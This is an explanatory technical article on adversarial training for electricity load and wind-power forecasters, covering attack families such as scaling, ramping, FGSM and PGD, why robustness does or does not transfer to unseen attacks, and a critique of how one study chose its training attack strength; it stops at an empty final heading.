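# Choosing the attacks used to train forecasting models, and how the choice affects robustness to unseen attacks

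## What does a defender choose when training a forecaster against attacks?

A forecaster is a model that predicts future values of a quantity from a window of past values, sometimes with other inputs such as weather predictions. Electricity utilities rely on forecasters to decide which plants to run and how much reserve to hold. The past values reach the model through meters, networks and outside suppliers, and anyone who breaks into one of these can alter the values and make the forecast less accurate. One defence is adversarial training, in which the defender alters the training inputs, keeps the correct targets, and fits the forecaster to the altered data so that similar tampering later does less harm. However, the defender has to invent these alterations, and a real attacker may make different ones.

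Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting through Adversarial Machine Learning*, worked with a simple case. Their neural network takes the hourly electricity loads of the past seven days, 168 numbers in all, and returns one number, the average load on the next day. They trained it on two years of data from one zone of a public forecasting competition and tested it on a third. Their measure of accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE:

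$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\left|\frac{y_m-\hat y_m}{y_m}\right|$$

Here $y_m$ is the true value on day $m$, $\hat y_m$ is the forecast and $N$ is the number of days. If the true loads on two days are 200 and 100 megawatts (MW) and the forecasts are 190 and 110, the errors are 5% and 10% and the MAPE is 7.5%. The network's clean error, meaning its MAPE on unaltered input, was 7.6%.

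### Tampering with the input, not with the training data

The attacks considered here happen at prediction time. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026), for example, the defender builds the forecaster from attack-free history. Once it is running, the attacker replaces each true value $y_k$ with $y_k + a_k$ but leaves the model unchanged. Security researchers call this evasion, and they call it poisoning when the attacker corrupts the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur, and the OECD's summary of it lists evasion and poisoning separately.

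*Forecasting*, a long review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), mentions a poisoning algorithm that defeats load forecasters even when they include anomaly detection. Adversarial training does not address poisoning, because it starts from records that the defender believes to be clean. Tang and colleagues note that the defender often gets these records by running anomaly detection on the raw data.

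Unlike separate images, a forecaster's successive input windows overlap, so if a 168-hour window advances one hour at a time, the same reading appears in 168 windows. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that most published attacks compute a separate change for every window. An attack might then raise the same reading by 20 MW for one forecast and lower it by 20 MW for the next, which is impossible for an attacker who alters a stored record once. A defender who trains against such attacks is preparing for an attacker with more freedom than many real attackers would have.

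### The min-max objective and a cheaper substitute

The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, use the same objective for forecasters:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

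The forecaster $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. Each training example, drawn from the data $D$, consists of an input window $x$ and the true outcome $y$. The attacker adds to $x$ a change $\delta$ from a set $S$ of permitted changes, and $L$ is the loss, for instance the squared error. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the permitted change that maximizes the loss on each example. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses the weights that make the average of these maximum losses as small as possible.

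In practice, training alternates between attacking the model and adjusting its weights. An attack algorithm searches for a change to each example that is harmful under the current weights. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered inputs, with $y$ unchanged. The old changes may no longer be the harmful ones after this adjustment, so Heinrich and colleagues generate new ones at every iteration. They train only on altered examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), an early paper on images, gave clean and altered examples equal weight.

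The objective is attractive because a small worst-case loss guarantees that no change in $S$ does much damage, however an attacker finds it. The guarantee covers only changes inside $S$, and it holds only to the extent that the search during training came close to the true worst case.

Tang and colleagues state a version of this objective but train on a different one. They alter the training data once, before the first iteration, by applying a fixed recipe such as "multiply these hours by a constant", and reuse the same altered examples throughout training. If $T$ stands for the recipe, the defender now minimises $\mathbb{E}[L(f_\theta(T(x)),y)]$, which has no inner maximum. One reason for the change is that it takes much less computation. The other is that a search is hardly necessary, because any change to the load window produces a different output. That is true, but it is a weak reason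 to drop the search, because a different output need not be badly wrong, and the search is meant to find changes that produce badly wrong ones.

### Why a forecaster is not a classifier

An attack on a classifier succeeds when it flips the label. A forecaster returns a continuous quantity that shifts a little with nearly any change to the input, so success is a matter of degree and the tester has to measure how far the error rises. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, note that forecasts also often cover several future steps, several correlated series, and a probability distribution, whereas a classifier would give a single answer.

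A more troublesome difference is that some input changes *should* change the forecast. Goodfellow and colleagues could argue that a classifier ought to ignore a change smaller than the precision of a camera's sensor, because it carries no information. That argument does not apply to load readings. If yesterday evening's load appears 20% higher than usual, someone may have forged the reading, or there may have been a cold snap that will last into tomorrow. Adversarial training keeps the target fixed while the input changes, so it pushes the forecaster towards ignoring both forged and real changes.

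Heinrich and colleagues handled this by keeping the permitted changes physically small. They let the attacker shift wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second, which on the power curve of a common turbine should never alter the true output by more than 10% of its rated power. In one of their examples, making the forecast for a single wind farm match the attacker's chosen pattern required changes 20 times larger, and the forged wind speeds then often had much the same shape as the forecast. They took this as a sign that the model was behaving in a physically correct way. It would be odd to count the changed forecast as a weakness, because the input described different weather.

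### Measuring the size of a change

The set $S$ usually consists of all changes below a certain size, so the defender must define "size". Suppose the attacker alters three readings by +3, −4 and 0 MW.

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change: 4.

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size that an attack may have under the stated norm. The same budget allows different attacks under different norms. An L∞ budget of 4 MW lets the attacker move all three readings by 4 MW each, for a total of 12 MW, whereas an L1 budget of 4 MW limits the total change across the three readings to 4 MW. L∞ is the most common choice, according to Su and colleagues. It suits an attacker who can change every input but must keep each change inconspicuous, and it poorly describes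 one who controls a single meter and can report any value.

### Families of attack

An attack family is a general way of altering the input. The simplest families are templates, which an attacker can apply without knowing anything about the forecaster. In the load-forecasting work, a scaling attack multiplies a run of consecutive readings by a constant, and a ramping attack raises them gradually and then lets them fall back. A random attack picks hours at random and multiplies all their readings by the same constant. Petropoulos and colleagues also list pulse and smooth-curve templates, though Tang and colleagues claim that suitable settings or combinations of their three templates can represent many others.

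Gradient attacks use the forecaster itself. The gradient of the loss shows, for each input, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

Every reading with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever direction increases the error. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

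$$\delta^{k+1}=\text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{k}+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{k}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Clipping limits the change in each reading to at most ε. Su and colleagues define projected gradient descent (PGD) as BIM from a random starting point within the budget. The random start makes the search less likely to get stuck at a poor solution. Heinrich and colleagues instead start PGD from the unaltered input, because a random start made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

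In the third family, random noise, the attacker draws changes at random and rescales them to the budget. For example, a forecaster might multiply three readings of 100 MW by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.3 and add the results, and its forecast might already be slightly too high. With an L∞ budget of 4 MW, FGSM changes the readings by +4, −4 and +4 MW, which raises the forecast by 4 MW. Scaling all three readings by 1.04 also changes each by 4 MW, but the effects partly cancel and the forecast rises by only 2.4 MW. Noise with a mean of zero does not change the forecast on average.

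PGD can increase a large network's error far more than random noise does. Heinrich and colleagues tested both on a convolutional network that forecasts Germany's wind power from weather maps. Without an attack, the root mean square error was 5.24% of installed capacity. It was about the same, 5.22%, when they drew noise 100 times per example and kept the most harmful draw. PGD within the same budget raised it to 46.18%.

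Training on noise gives little protection against attacks, at least for images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on noisy inputs, but these still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, compared with 17.9% for a classifier trained on FGSM examples.

### What the defender has to settle

An attack family's configuration is the group of settings that defines a specific attack within it. Tang and colleagues stress that the defender doesn't know which family or configuration a real attacker will use. The defender must still choose both before training, and the choices in the load and wind studies were very different.

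| Choice | Load forecaster (Tang and colleagues) | Wind-power forecasters (Heinrich and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Scaling, ramping or random template | PGD |
| Strength | A scaling factor or ramp rate | L∞ budget of 0.15 on standardised wind speeds |
| Inputs changed | A share of the 168 readings; for scaling and ramping also their position | Wind speeds only, not past power measurements |
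| Attacker's goal | None built in | Largest possible error |
| Search effort | None; examples made once | 100 steps per example, repeated at every iteration |

The choice of inputs is harder when a forecaster takes many series as input. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to distort the forecast for one stock without altering its own price history, by trading other stocks to move their prices. They therefore limit both the number of series the attack may alter and the size of each change.

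Attacks also differ in their goals. The survey of earlier work in *INTARG* (2026) includes attacks meant to make the forecast too high or too low and attacks meant to steer it to a chosen result.

The choice of search effort depends mostly on compute, since every extra step requires another pass through the network. *Fast is better than free* (Wong and Rice, 2020) reports that, for image classifiers, training with FGSM from a random start is as effective as training with PGD. Combined with other speed-ups, it took 6 minutes to reach a level of robustness that had taken an earlier accelerated method 10 hours. Defenders can always use their own model's gradients for training, even if no real attacker could obtain them.

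### Five meanings of "unseen"

The training attack generates the training examples, and the test attack is used to measure the finished forecaster's robustness. Robustness transfers when a forecaster's robustness to the training attack extends to the test attack. (A "transfer attack" is a single perturbation that fools several models, which is a different use of the word.) An unseen attack is a test attack that differs from the training attack, and it can differ in at least five ways.

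- The search method is new but the permitted changes are the same. The defender trains with FGSM, say, and the tester runs PGD with the same budget.
- The attack is stronger: a larger ε, or a scaling factor of 2 where training used 1.2.
- It changes other inputs, such as Monday's readings instead of Sunday's, or a different series altogether.
- It has another goal. The defender trained against error in general, and the attacker wants the forecast to stay low all night.
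- It comes from another family, for example ramping after training on scaling.

Some kinds of unseen attack are harder to defend against than others. A new search method stays within the guarantee of the min-max objective, provided that the training search was good enough. A stronger attack can fall outside $S$, where the guarantee doesn't apply. An attack from a new family may or may not fall outside $S$. For example, scaling a reading of 1,000 MW by 1.02 adds 20 MW, which an L∞ budget of 20 MW already permits, so a defender who trained with PGD under that budget has in a sense covered it. Real tests also tend to mix the categories. If the test attack differs from the training attack in family, strength and position at once, nobody can tell from a good result which of the differences would have caused trouble alone.

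## Why can training against one attack protect against another?

The min-max guarantee covers only the changes in the permitted set, but a defender needs some protection beyond it. A linear forecaster is the easiest place to see when such protection is likely, because simple algebra gives the exact effect of any training attack. Its forecast is

$$f(x)=b+w^\top x$$

where $w$ holds one weight per input and $b$ is a constant. An attack that adds $v$ to the input shifts the forecast by $w^\top v$, whatever the input was. Two attacks that look nothing alike therefore do the same damage if they have the same $w^\top v$, and a defence that shrinks the relevant weights works against both.

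### A penalty and an offset

Suppose the defender trains on $x+\delta$ with squared loss and draws $\delta$ at random, independently of the data. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $\delta$, which is the average attack, and let $\Sigma$ be its covariance matrix, which describes how the attack varies around that average. The error on a training example is $y-b-w^\top x-w^\top\delta$. The mean of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its mean, so the expected loss is

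$$\text{Var}(y-w^\top x)+w^\top\Sigma w+\big(\mathbb{E}[y-w^\top x]-b-w^\top\mu\big)^2$$

The first two terms separate because $\delta$ is independent of the data. The constant $b$ appears only in the third term, and the best choice, $b=\mathbb{E}[y-w^\top x]-w^\top\mu$, makes that term zero. This leaves

$$\text{Var}(y-w^\top x)+w^\top\Sigma w$$

Without an attack, the defender would minimise the first term alone. The second term is a penalty equal to the variance that the attack adds to the forecast. It pushes training towards weights that respond less in the directions in which the attack varies. The average attack changes only $b$. With the best $b$, the mean forecast on clean input is $\mathbb{E}[y]-w^\top\mu$, which is too low by $w^\top\mu$, or too high if $w^\top\mu$ is negative.

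*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) derives the same penalty for linear models whose training alterations average to zero. If the alteration is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ on every input, the penalty is $\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2$, the one ridge regression uses to keep weights small. The paper also finds that the biases altered training data can introduce harm regression more than classification. This makes sense because a biased score often leaves the predicted class unchanged, whereas bias in a forecast directly affects its error.

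The derivation assumes that training keeps drawing new changes to the examples. According to experiments by Lin and colleagues, generating the altered examples only once, as Tang and colleagues do, can give noticeably different results, even in a linear model.

The same algebra gives the error under an unseen attack. If the test attack has mean $\nu$ and covariance $T$ and is also independent of the data, the trained forecaster's expected squared error is

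$$\text{Var}(y-w^\top x)+w^\top T w+\big(w^\top(\nu-\mu)\big)^2$$

Training helps with both the middle and last terms if it has reduced the weights that the test attack exploits. It also helps with the last term if the average test attack resembles the average training attack. Only the reduction in weights is robustness in the usual sense. An offset corrects for one expected attack and can be badly wrong for another.

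### Scaling attacks on logarithmic inputs

Tang and colleagues take the natural logarithm of each load reading before training their forecaster. Multiplying a reading by λ adds ln λ to its logarithm, so a scaling attack adds a fixed vector $c$ to the log readings, with ln λ at the attacked hours and zero elsewhere.

If the defender applies the same upward scaling to every training window, then $\mu=c$ and $\Sigma=0$. The penalty is then zero, so training finds the same weights as on clean data and changes only the constant, by $-w^\top c$.

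For example, suppose the attacked hours have a total weight of 0.3 and the defender doubles their readings during training. Then $w^\top c$ is 0.3 × ln 2 = 0.208. This attack would make an ordinary forecaster 23% too high, and training removes that error completely, but it also makes the forecaster 19% too low on clean data. If an attacker halves the same readings instead, the log forecast falls by another 0.208, and the trained forecaster is 34% too low. The ordinary forecaster would have been only 19% too low. The offset always lowers the forecast, so it adds to the error from a downward attack.

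Training on equal numbers of clean and scaled windows does better. The perturbation $\delta$ is then either zero or $c$, with mean $c/2$ and covariance $cc^\top/4$, so the penalty is $(w^\top c)^2/4$ and the offset is half as large as before. Under a downward attack of the same size, the average log error is $-\tfrac{3}{2}w^\top c$. This improves on ordinary training only if the penalty has cut $w^\top c$ by more than a third.

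It isn't entirely clear which case applies to the load study. Tang and colleagues describe adding altered examples to the training data, but their update formula uses only the altered ones. In their experiments, error on clean data rose with the scaling factor used in training, which either an offset or a loss of useful sensitivity would cause.

Other ways of scaling the training windows give other penalties and offsets:

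| Training data | Penalty | Clean forecasts too low by |
|---|---|---|
| Every window shifted by $c$ | None | $w^\top c$ |
| Half clean, half shifted by $c$ | $(w^\top c)^2/4$ | $w^\top c/2$ |
| Half shifted by $c$, half by $-c$ | $(w^\top c)^2$ | 0 |
| Each hour scaled by λ with probability $p$, independently | $p(1-p)(\ln\lambda)^2\,\|w\|_2^2$ | $p\ln\lambda\sum_i w_i$ |

Scaling up as often as down removes the offset and gives a larger penalty, but the penalty from scaling a fixed block of hours still depends only on the block's total weight. A block of two hours with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 has a total weight of zero and incurs no penalty, yet an attacker who doubles only the first hour's value raises the log forecast by 0.347. Scaling each hour independently penalises each weight separately, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel.

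### Training against the worst case

A gradient attack does not fit this derivation, because the attacker chooses $\delta$ after looking at the model and the true outcome. For a linear forecaster, though, the worst case has an exact formula. Let $e=y-b-w^\top x$ be the clean residual, the error before any attack. The attack changes it to $e-w^\top\delta$. With an L∞ budget of ε,

$$|w^\top\delta|\le\sum_i|w_i||\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

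A single FGSM step reaches this limit and makes the existing error larger, so the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(e-w^\top\delta)^2=\big(|e|+\varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2$$

The extra steps of PGD gain nothing.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) starts from the general version of this formula, in which a budget in another norm replaces $\|w\|_1$ with the dual of that norm. An L2 budget gives $\|w\|_2$, and an L1 budget gives the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best to use the whole budget on one input. The paper shows that L∞ training closely resembles the Lasso, a regression method that penalises $\|w\|_1$ and sets many weights to zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten inputs, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable weights as the strength of the attack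 or penalty varied.

They also show that when the training attack's budget is above a threshold that depends on the data, the best weights are all zero. The model then returns the same number for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless for forecasting. When there are more input variables than training examples, every budget below a second threshold produces the same model, the one that fits the training data exactly with the smallest dual norm.

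Worst-case training also tends to avoid the offset. The harmful direction depends on the sign of the residual, so the search raises some forecasts and lowers others. If the clean residuals are symmetric around zero, the best $b$ for any given weights is the same as in training without an attack.

The main reason to expect transfer is an inequality that holds for every perturbation $v$:

$$|w^\top v|\le\|w\|_1\,\|v\|_\infty$$

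If training reduces $\|w\|_1$ from 1 to 0.6, no attack can shift the forecast by more than 0.6 times its largest change to any input, whether $v$ came from a scaling template, a ramp, random noise or a search aimed at a particular forecast. This remains true when the change exceeds the training budget, because the limit grows in proportion to $\|v\|_\infty$.

However, reducing the upper limit on damage does not guarantee less damage from every attack. An unseen attack that did much less damage than the limit allowed before training may do more afterward. The limit is also loose for an attacker who makes a large change to a single reading.

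The choice of norm also affects whether protection carries over. For example, a forecaster might have 168 inputs, each with a weight of 1/168. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every input mostly cancels, so the forecast moves with a standard deviation of only 0.0077. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 can move the forecast by the full 0.1, which is 13 times that standard deviation. Noise training gives the model little reason to change these weights, because they add little to its penalty.

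Ribeiro and colleagues find the same factor in a more general setting. They give an upper bound on the extra error that an L∞ attack causes in linear models that fit the training data exactly with the smallest L2 norm, and this bound grows with the square root of the number of inputs. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives conditions under which the error under attack grows without limit as the model gains inputs, even as its error on clean test data falls to zero.

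### When training moves the weakness to another input

Inputs to a forecaster often carry overlapping information. If training penalizes reliance on one input, the forecaster can rely on another instead. An illustrative example with three readings shows how this can prevent protection against one attack from extending to another.

Suppose each log reading equals the log load to be forecast plus an independent error, with error variances of 0.024, 0.048 and 0.144. Suppose also that the weights must sum to 1, so that the forecast follows the general level of the load. The weights that minimize the forecast's squared error are then inversely proportional to the error variances, which gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

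The defender now doubles the first reading in half of the training windows. This raises the variance of that reading's error by (ln 2)²/4, or 0.12, to 0.144, the same as the third reading's. The best weights become (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

| Attack | Shift in log forecast before training | Shift after training |
|---|---|---|
| Double the first reading | 0.416 (+52%) | 0.139 (+15%) |
| Double the second reading | 0.208 (+23%) | 0.416 (+52%) |
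| Double the third reading | 0.069 (+7%) | 0.139 (+15%) |
| Double all three | 0.693 (+100%) | 0.693 (+100%) |

The training succeeded by the defender's own measure, since the new weights have half the mean squared error of the old ones on the mixture of clean and altered windows, even if the old ones get the best possible offset. The attack on the first reading does a third of the damage it did before. But the forecaster is now exactly as vulnerable to an attack on the second reading as it used to be to one on the first. The learned offset lowers every forecast by only 0.069, so doubling the second reading still leaves a net log error of 0.347, far above 0.208.

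The absolute weights sum to 1 both before and after training, so the inequality above gives the same limit on the damage and no reason to expect an improvement here.

Worst-case training could not have lowered that limit either, as long as the weights had to sum to 1. To reduce $\|w\|_1$ further, the defender would have to let the forecaster respond less to real changes in the load level.

### What fails to carry over to neural networks

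A linear forecaster is equally sensitive everywhere, because its gradient is $w$ at every input. A neural network's gradient changes from one input to the next. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the penalty becomes in that case. For noise with variance $\eta^2$ on each input, minimising the noisy loss is approximately equivalent to minimising

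$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big]+\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2^2\big]$$

For a linear model, the second term is again the ridge penalty. For a network, the result requires noise that is small, has zero mean and is uncorrelated across inputs. The data set must also be large, and the network must be flexible enough to approximate the average outcome for each input. Otherwise, a further term that depends on the network's curvature may not vanish.

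The penalty applies only to gradients at the training inputs. A network can be insensitive to small changes around ordinary load windows but very sensitive slightly further away, where a strong attack would move the input. Bishop's approximation is guaranteed only for small changes, so it may not hold for a change as large as doubling a day's readings.

*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar result for kernel models, which are linear in a fixed set of nonlinear features of the input. Training on altered data again has two effects, averaging the features and penalizing the variance of the output. Both are approximations that assume the alteration hardly changes the features.

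The inequality behind transfer weakens in the same way. For a smooth network it becomes

$$|f(x+v)-f(x)|\le\Big(\max_{0\le t\le 1}\|\nabla_x f(x+tv)\|_1\Big)\,\|v\|_\infty$$

The defender would need to know the gradient along the whole path from the clean input to the altered one, but adversarial training doesn't limit the gradient outside the training budget.

A network can also avoid the penalty altogether. A linear forecaster trained on a mixture of clean and scaled windows becomes less sensitive because it has to use the same weights and constant for both. A network could instead learn to recognise the abrupt jump at the edge of a scaled block and correct only the windows that contain one. It would then do well on clean data and on the training attack while remaining just as sensitive to everything else.

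Image classifiers can fail badly on distortions they weren't trained on, although this evidence concerns random distortions rather than deliberate attacks. In a linear model, training on one kind of noise should help against another if both affect each input independently, because any such noise leads to a separate penalty on each weight. But *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports that networks trained on uniform noise stayed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa. Even networks trained on eight other distortions reached only about 11% to 14% accuracy on whichever of these two noises was left out. A review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), describes better-than-human performance on the distortion used in training and little or no generalisation to others.

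Forecasting networks may not fail so completely. In *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) report that randomised methods improved forecasts under additive adversarial attacks. These methods included training on noisy inputs and randomised smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, though their formulas extend to models that pass the input through a fixed linear map before fitting the weights.

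## How strong should the training attack be when the real one is unknown?

A weak training attack can leave the forecaster exposed to strong attacks, while a strong one makes it less accurate on the many days when nobody attacks. Tang and colleagues treated this as a selection problem for load forecasting in January 2020. They tried many training attacks, discarded those that reduced accuracy on clean data too much, and chose among the rest by simulating attacks on the trained forecasters.

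Their data come from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012 (GEFCom2012), which covers four and a half years of hourly loads in 20 zones. They trained on zone 1's data from 2004 and 2005 and tested on its data from 2006. Their network has one hidden layer of 50 units.

### The templates and their settings

Number the hours of the input week from 1, the oldest, to 168, the most recent. A scaling attack multiplies every reading in a block by a constant λ:

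$$x_i^*=\lambda x_i,\qquad i=n_s,\dots,n_e$$

Two more settings fix the block. The share $p$ gives its length, and γ is the number of hours between its end and the end of the week:

$$n_e=168-\gamma,\qquad n_s=n_e+1-168p$$

With γ = 0 and $p$ = 0.0119, for instance, the attack changes only hours 167 and 168.

A ramping attack uses the same kind of block, but λ is now a rate of increase per hour:

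$$x_i^*=\begin{cases}[1+\lambda(i-n_s)]\,x_i & \text{up to the middle of the block}\\ [1+\lambda(n_e-i)]\,x_i & \text{after it}\end{cases}$$

A 12-hour ramp at a rate of 0.04 leaves the first and last hours unchanged and raises the middle two by 20%. A random attack has only two settings, the share $p$ and the factor λ, because it has no fixed position.

Tang and colleagues varied λ from 0.4 to 2 for scaling and random attacks and from 0 to 1 for ramps. A scaling attack could last at most one day, but a ramp could last the whole week. The strongest ramps are unrealistic, since a ramp with λ = 1 over a full week multiplies the middle readings by 84.

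### Selection in three stages

The defender begins by setting a limit on the clean MAPE. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. For every configuration of every family, train a forecaster and measure its clean MAPE. Discard the configuration if the MAPE exceeds the limit.
2. Within each family, test the remaining forecasters against that family's attacks in many configurations. Keep the one with the lowest overall error.
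3. Test each family's winner against the attacks of all the families, and choose the one that does best overall.

The early limit on clean error makes the final comparison fairer, because no attack family can rank first at the expense of much more clean accuracy than the others. In the study, the three finalists had clean MAPEs of 9.78% for scaling, 9.80% for ramping and 9.72% for random attacks.

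All this requires training a great many networks, which is affordable because Tang and colleagues generate the altered examples only once for each.

### What a 10% limit allows

The next table gives the MAPE on clean data, in percent, after training on scaling attacks that end at the most recent hour. The ordinary network has a MAPE of 7.6% on clean data.

| Scaling factor in training | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
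|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8.17 | 8.83 | 9.15 | 10.38 | 11.12 |
| 1.4 | 8.69 | 9.81 | 11.22 | 13.41 | 15.12 |
| 1.6 | 9.11 | 10.82 | 13.31 | 15.72 | 18.31 |
| 1.8 | 9.56 | 11.81 | 15.31 | 18.27 | 22.08 |
| 2.0 | 9.78 | 13.01 | 16.80 | 20.71 | 24.64 |

Doubling the values in the last two hours lowers clean accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and doubling those in the last ten lowers it by 17. With the limit at 10%, eight of the 25 configurations remain: all five that change two hours, the two mildest that change four, and the mildest that changes six.

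On the log scale that the network uses, an attack changes the input by a total of ln λ times the number of hours. Clean error rises almost in step with this total, a pattern that Tang and colleagues don't mention. Every surviving configuration has a total of 1.39 or less, and every discarded one 1.46 or more, so for blocks at the end of the week the 10% limit works much like an L1 budget of about 1.4 on the log readings.

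This would also explain why the three scaling configurations they carried forward performed similarly under scaling attacks. The configurations were six hours at 1.2, four hours at 1.4 and two hours at 2.0, and their total changes are 1.09, 1.35 and 1.39.

The same total harms clean accuracy less when it falls on older readings. The random finalist multiplies a tenth of the week's hours by 1.8. Its total is about 9.9, seven times the scaling finalist's, yet its clean error is slightly lower. Most of the hours it changes are days old, and the ordinary network was much more sensitive to recent hours.

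That sensitivity is one reason Tang and colleagues favour strong changes to recent hours. They also varied one setting at a time among the remaining configurations. A larger factor, a longer block and a block closer to the end of the week each tended to reduce the error under attack. The larger factor and the more recent block raised the error under some weak attacks, but the error stayed below 10%.

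However, a defender already near the limit on clean error can't increase both the factor and the length. Tang and colleagues chose to double the last two hours, although the three candidates performed similarly. Their results therefore support using most of the allowed clean error, and using it on recent hours, more than they support choosing a large factor over a long block.

### Where to set the limit

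To test a looser limit, Tang and colleagues compared forecasters with clean MAPEs of 9.78%, 15.31% and 20.71%. In the table, these correspond to training attacks that double the values for two hours, multiply them by 1.8 for six hours, and double them for eight hours. Forecasters trained on stronger attacks tended to have lower errors under strong scaling attacks but higher errors under weak ones or no attack. The pattern was the same for ramping and random attacks. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in general regression, where a larger attack budget in training helped most against large attacks but reduced clean accuracy.

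Tang and colleagues leave the limit to the defender and use 10% as an example. One way to choose it is to ask how often attacks would have to happen for the training to pay. Suppose that training adds $C$ percentage points to the error on clean days and removes $A$ points on attacked days. Suppose also that a point of error costs $k$ times as much on an attacked day. The training pays if the share of days with an attack is above

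$$q^*=\frac{C}{C+kA}$$

For doubling the last two hours, $C$ is 2.18. The study plots its errors under attack but doesn't tabulate them, so $A$ = 20 is used here for illustration. If all errors cost the same per point, attacks must occur on 9.8% of days, or 36 days a year. But a large error can leave a utility short of reserve, while a small one may only waste some fuel, and an attacker can pick the days when errors are most expensive. With $k$ = 10, four days a year are enough.

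A stronger training attack is worth using only if its extra protection outweighs the extra error on clean days. Moving from the 9.78% forecaster to the 20.71% one adds 10.93 points of error on clean days. If it removes another 10 points on attacked days and $k$ is still 10, attacks must again occur on about 36 days a year for the change to break even. Few utilities would expect that many, so a limit near 20% is hard to justify unless the stronger attack removes much more than 10 points.

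Another method may also make models robust with less loss of accuracy on clean data. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) trained against attacks that an optimiser found within a budget. This cut the error on attacked samples by more than half and raised MAPE on clean data by only 1%. The attacks differ from those of Tang and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

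For future work, Tang and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off by switching to the robust forecaster only when an anomaly detector raises an alarm. The relevant frequency is then the share of alarms that are real. If a detector catches six attacks a year and raises 54 false alarms, that share is 10%, whereas only 1.6% of all days have a detected attack. The drawback is that the ordinary forecaster is still used during attacks that raise no alarm, and undetected attacks were the original reason for making the forecaster robust.

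### Problems with the procedure

The procedure uses the 2006 data to discard configurations, choose among the rest and report the results, which makes the chosen configuration look somewhat better than it would in a new year. The bias in clean error is probably small, because the values in the table change too smoothly for luck to explain much of the pattern. It matters more for close decisions, such as multiplying four hours by 1.4, which passed the limit with 9.81% and might fail it in another year. The choice between configurations that perform almost equally could also easily change.

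The remedy is to select the attack's strength on one period and report results on a later one. The competition data include a year and a half that Tang and colleagues did not use. *Learning Data-Driven Uncertainty Set Partitions for Robust and Adaptive Energy Forecasting* (Stratigakos and Andrianesis, 2025) splits its wind-power data into training and validation sets without shuffling. The same precaution makes sense here, since shuffling would put nearly identical overlapping windows in both sets.

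The third stage uses results from every attack family to choose the winner, so testing on a new year of data would not fix it. An attack family can influence the selection even if it is absent from the winner's training examples. The winner's score is therefore weak evidence about a kind of attack the defender never considered.

"Best overall" also has no single definition. A plain average treats every configuration in the grid as equally likely, including ramps that multiply readings by 84, so the choice of grid is an assumption about the attacker. A utility that is mainly concerned about small, well-hidden changes should give those more weight.

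The grid includes factors below 1, which lower the readings, but the plotted comparisons of trained forecasters and all the training configurations in the tables use only attacks that raise them. A forecaster that simply shifted every forecast down would therefore look robust in these comparisons.

How serious this is depends on whether clean windows stay in the training set. The 2020 paper is ambiguous on this, but the 2019 conference version by Tang and colleagues says the model trains on both clean and malicious data.

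If the training data contains no clean windows, training on scaling or ramping can simply add an offset to a neural network, as in a linear model. If $f$ is the ordinary network and the attack changes the log inputs by $c$, the network that best fits the altered data is $f(x-c)$. Training can reach it by changing only the constants in the first layer.

If clean windows remain, this shortcut cannot fit both kinds of window. Testing the trained networks with factors below 1 would help show whether they had really become less sensitive.

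### Later ways to set the strength

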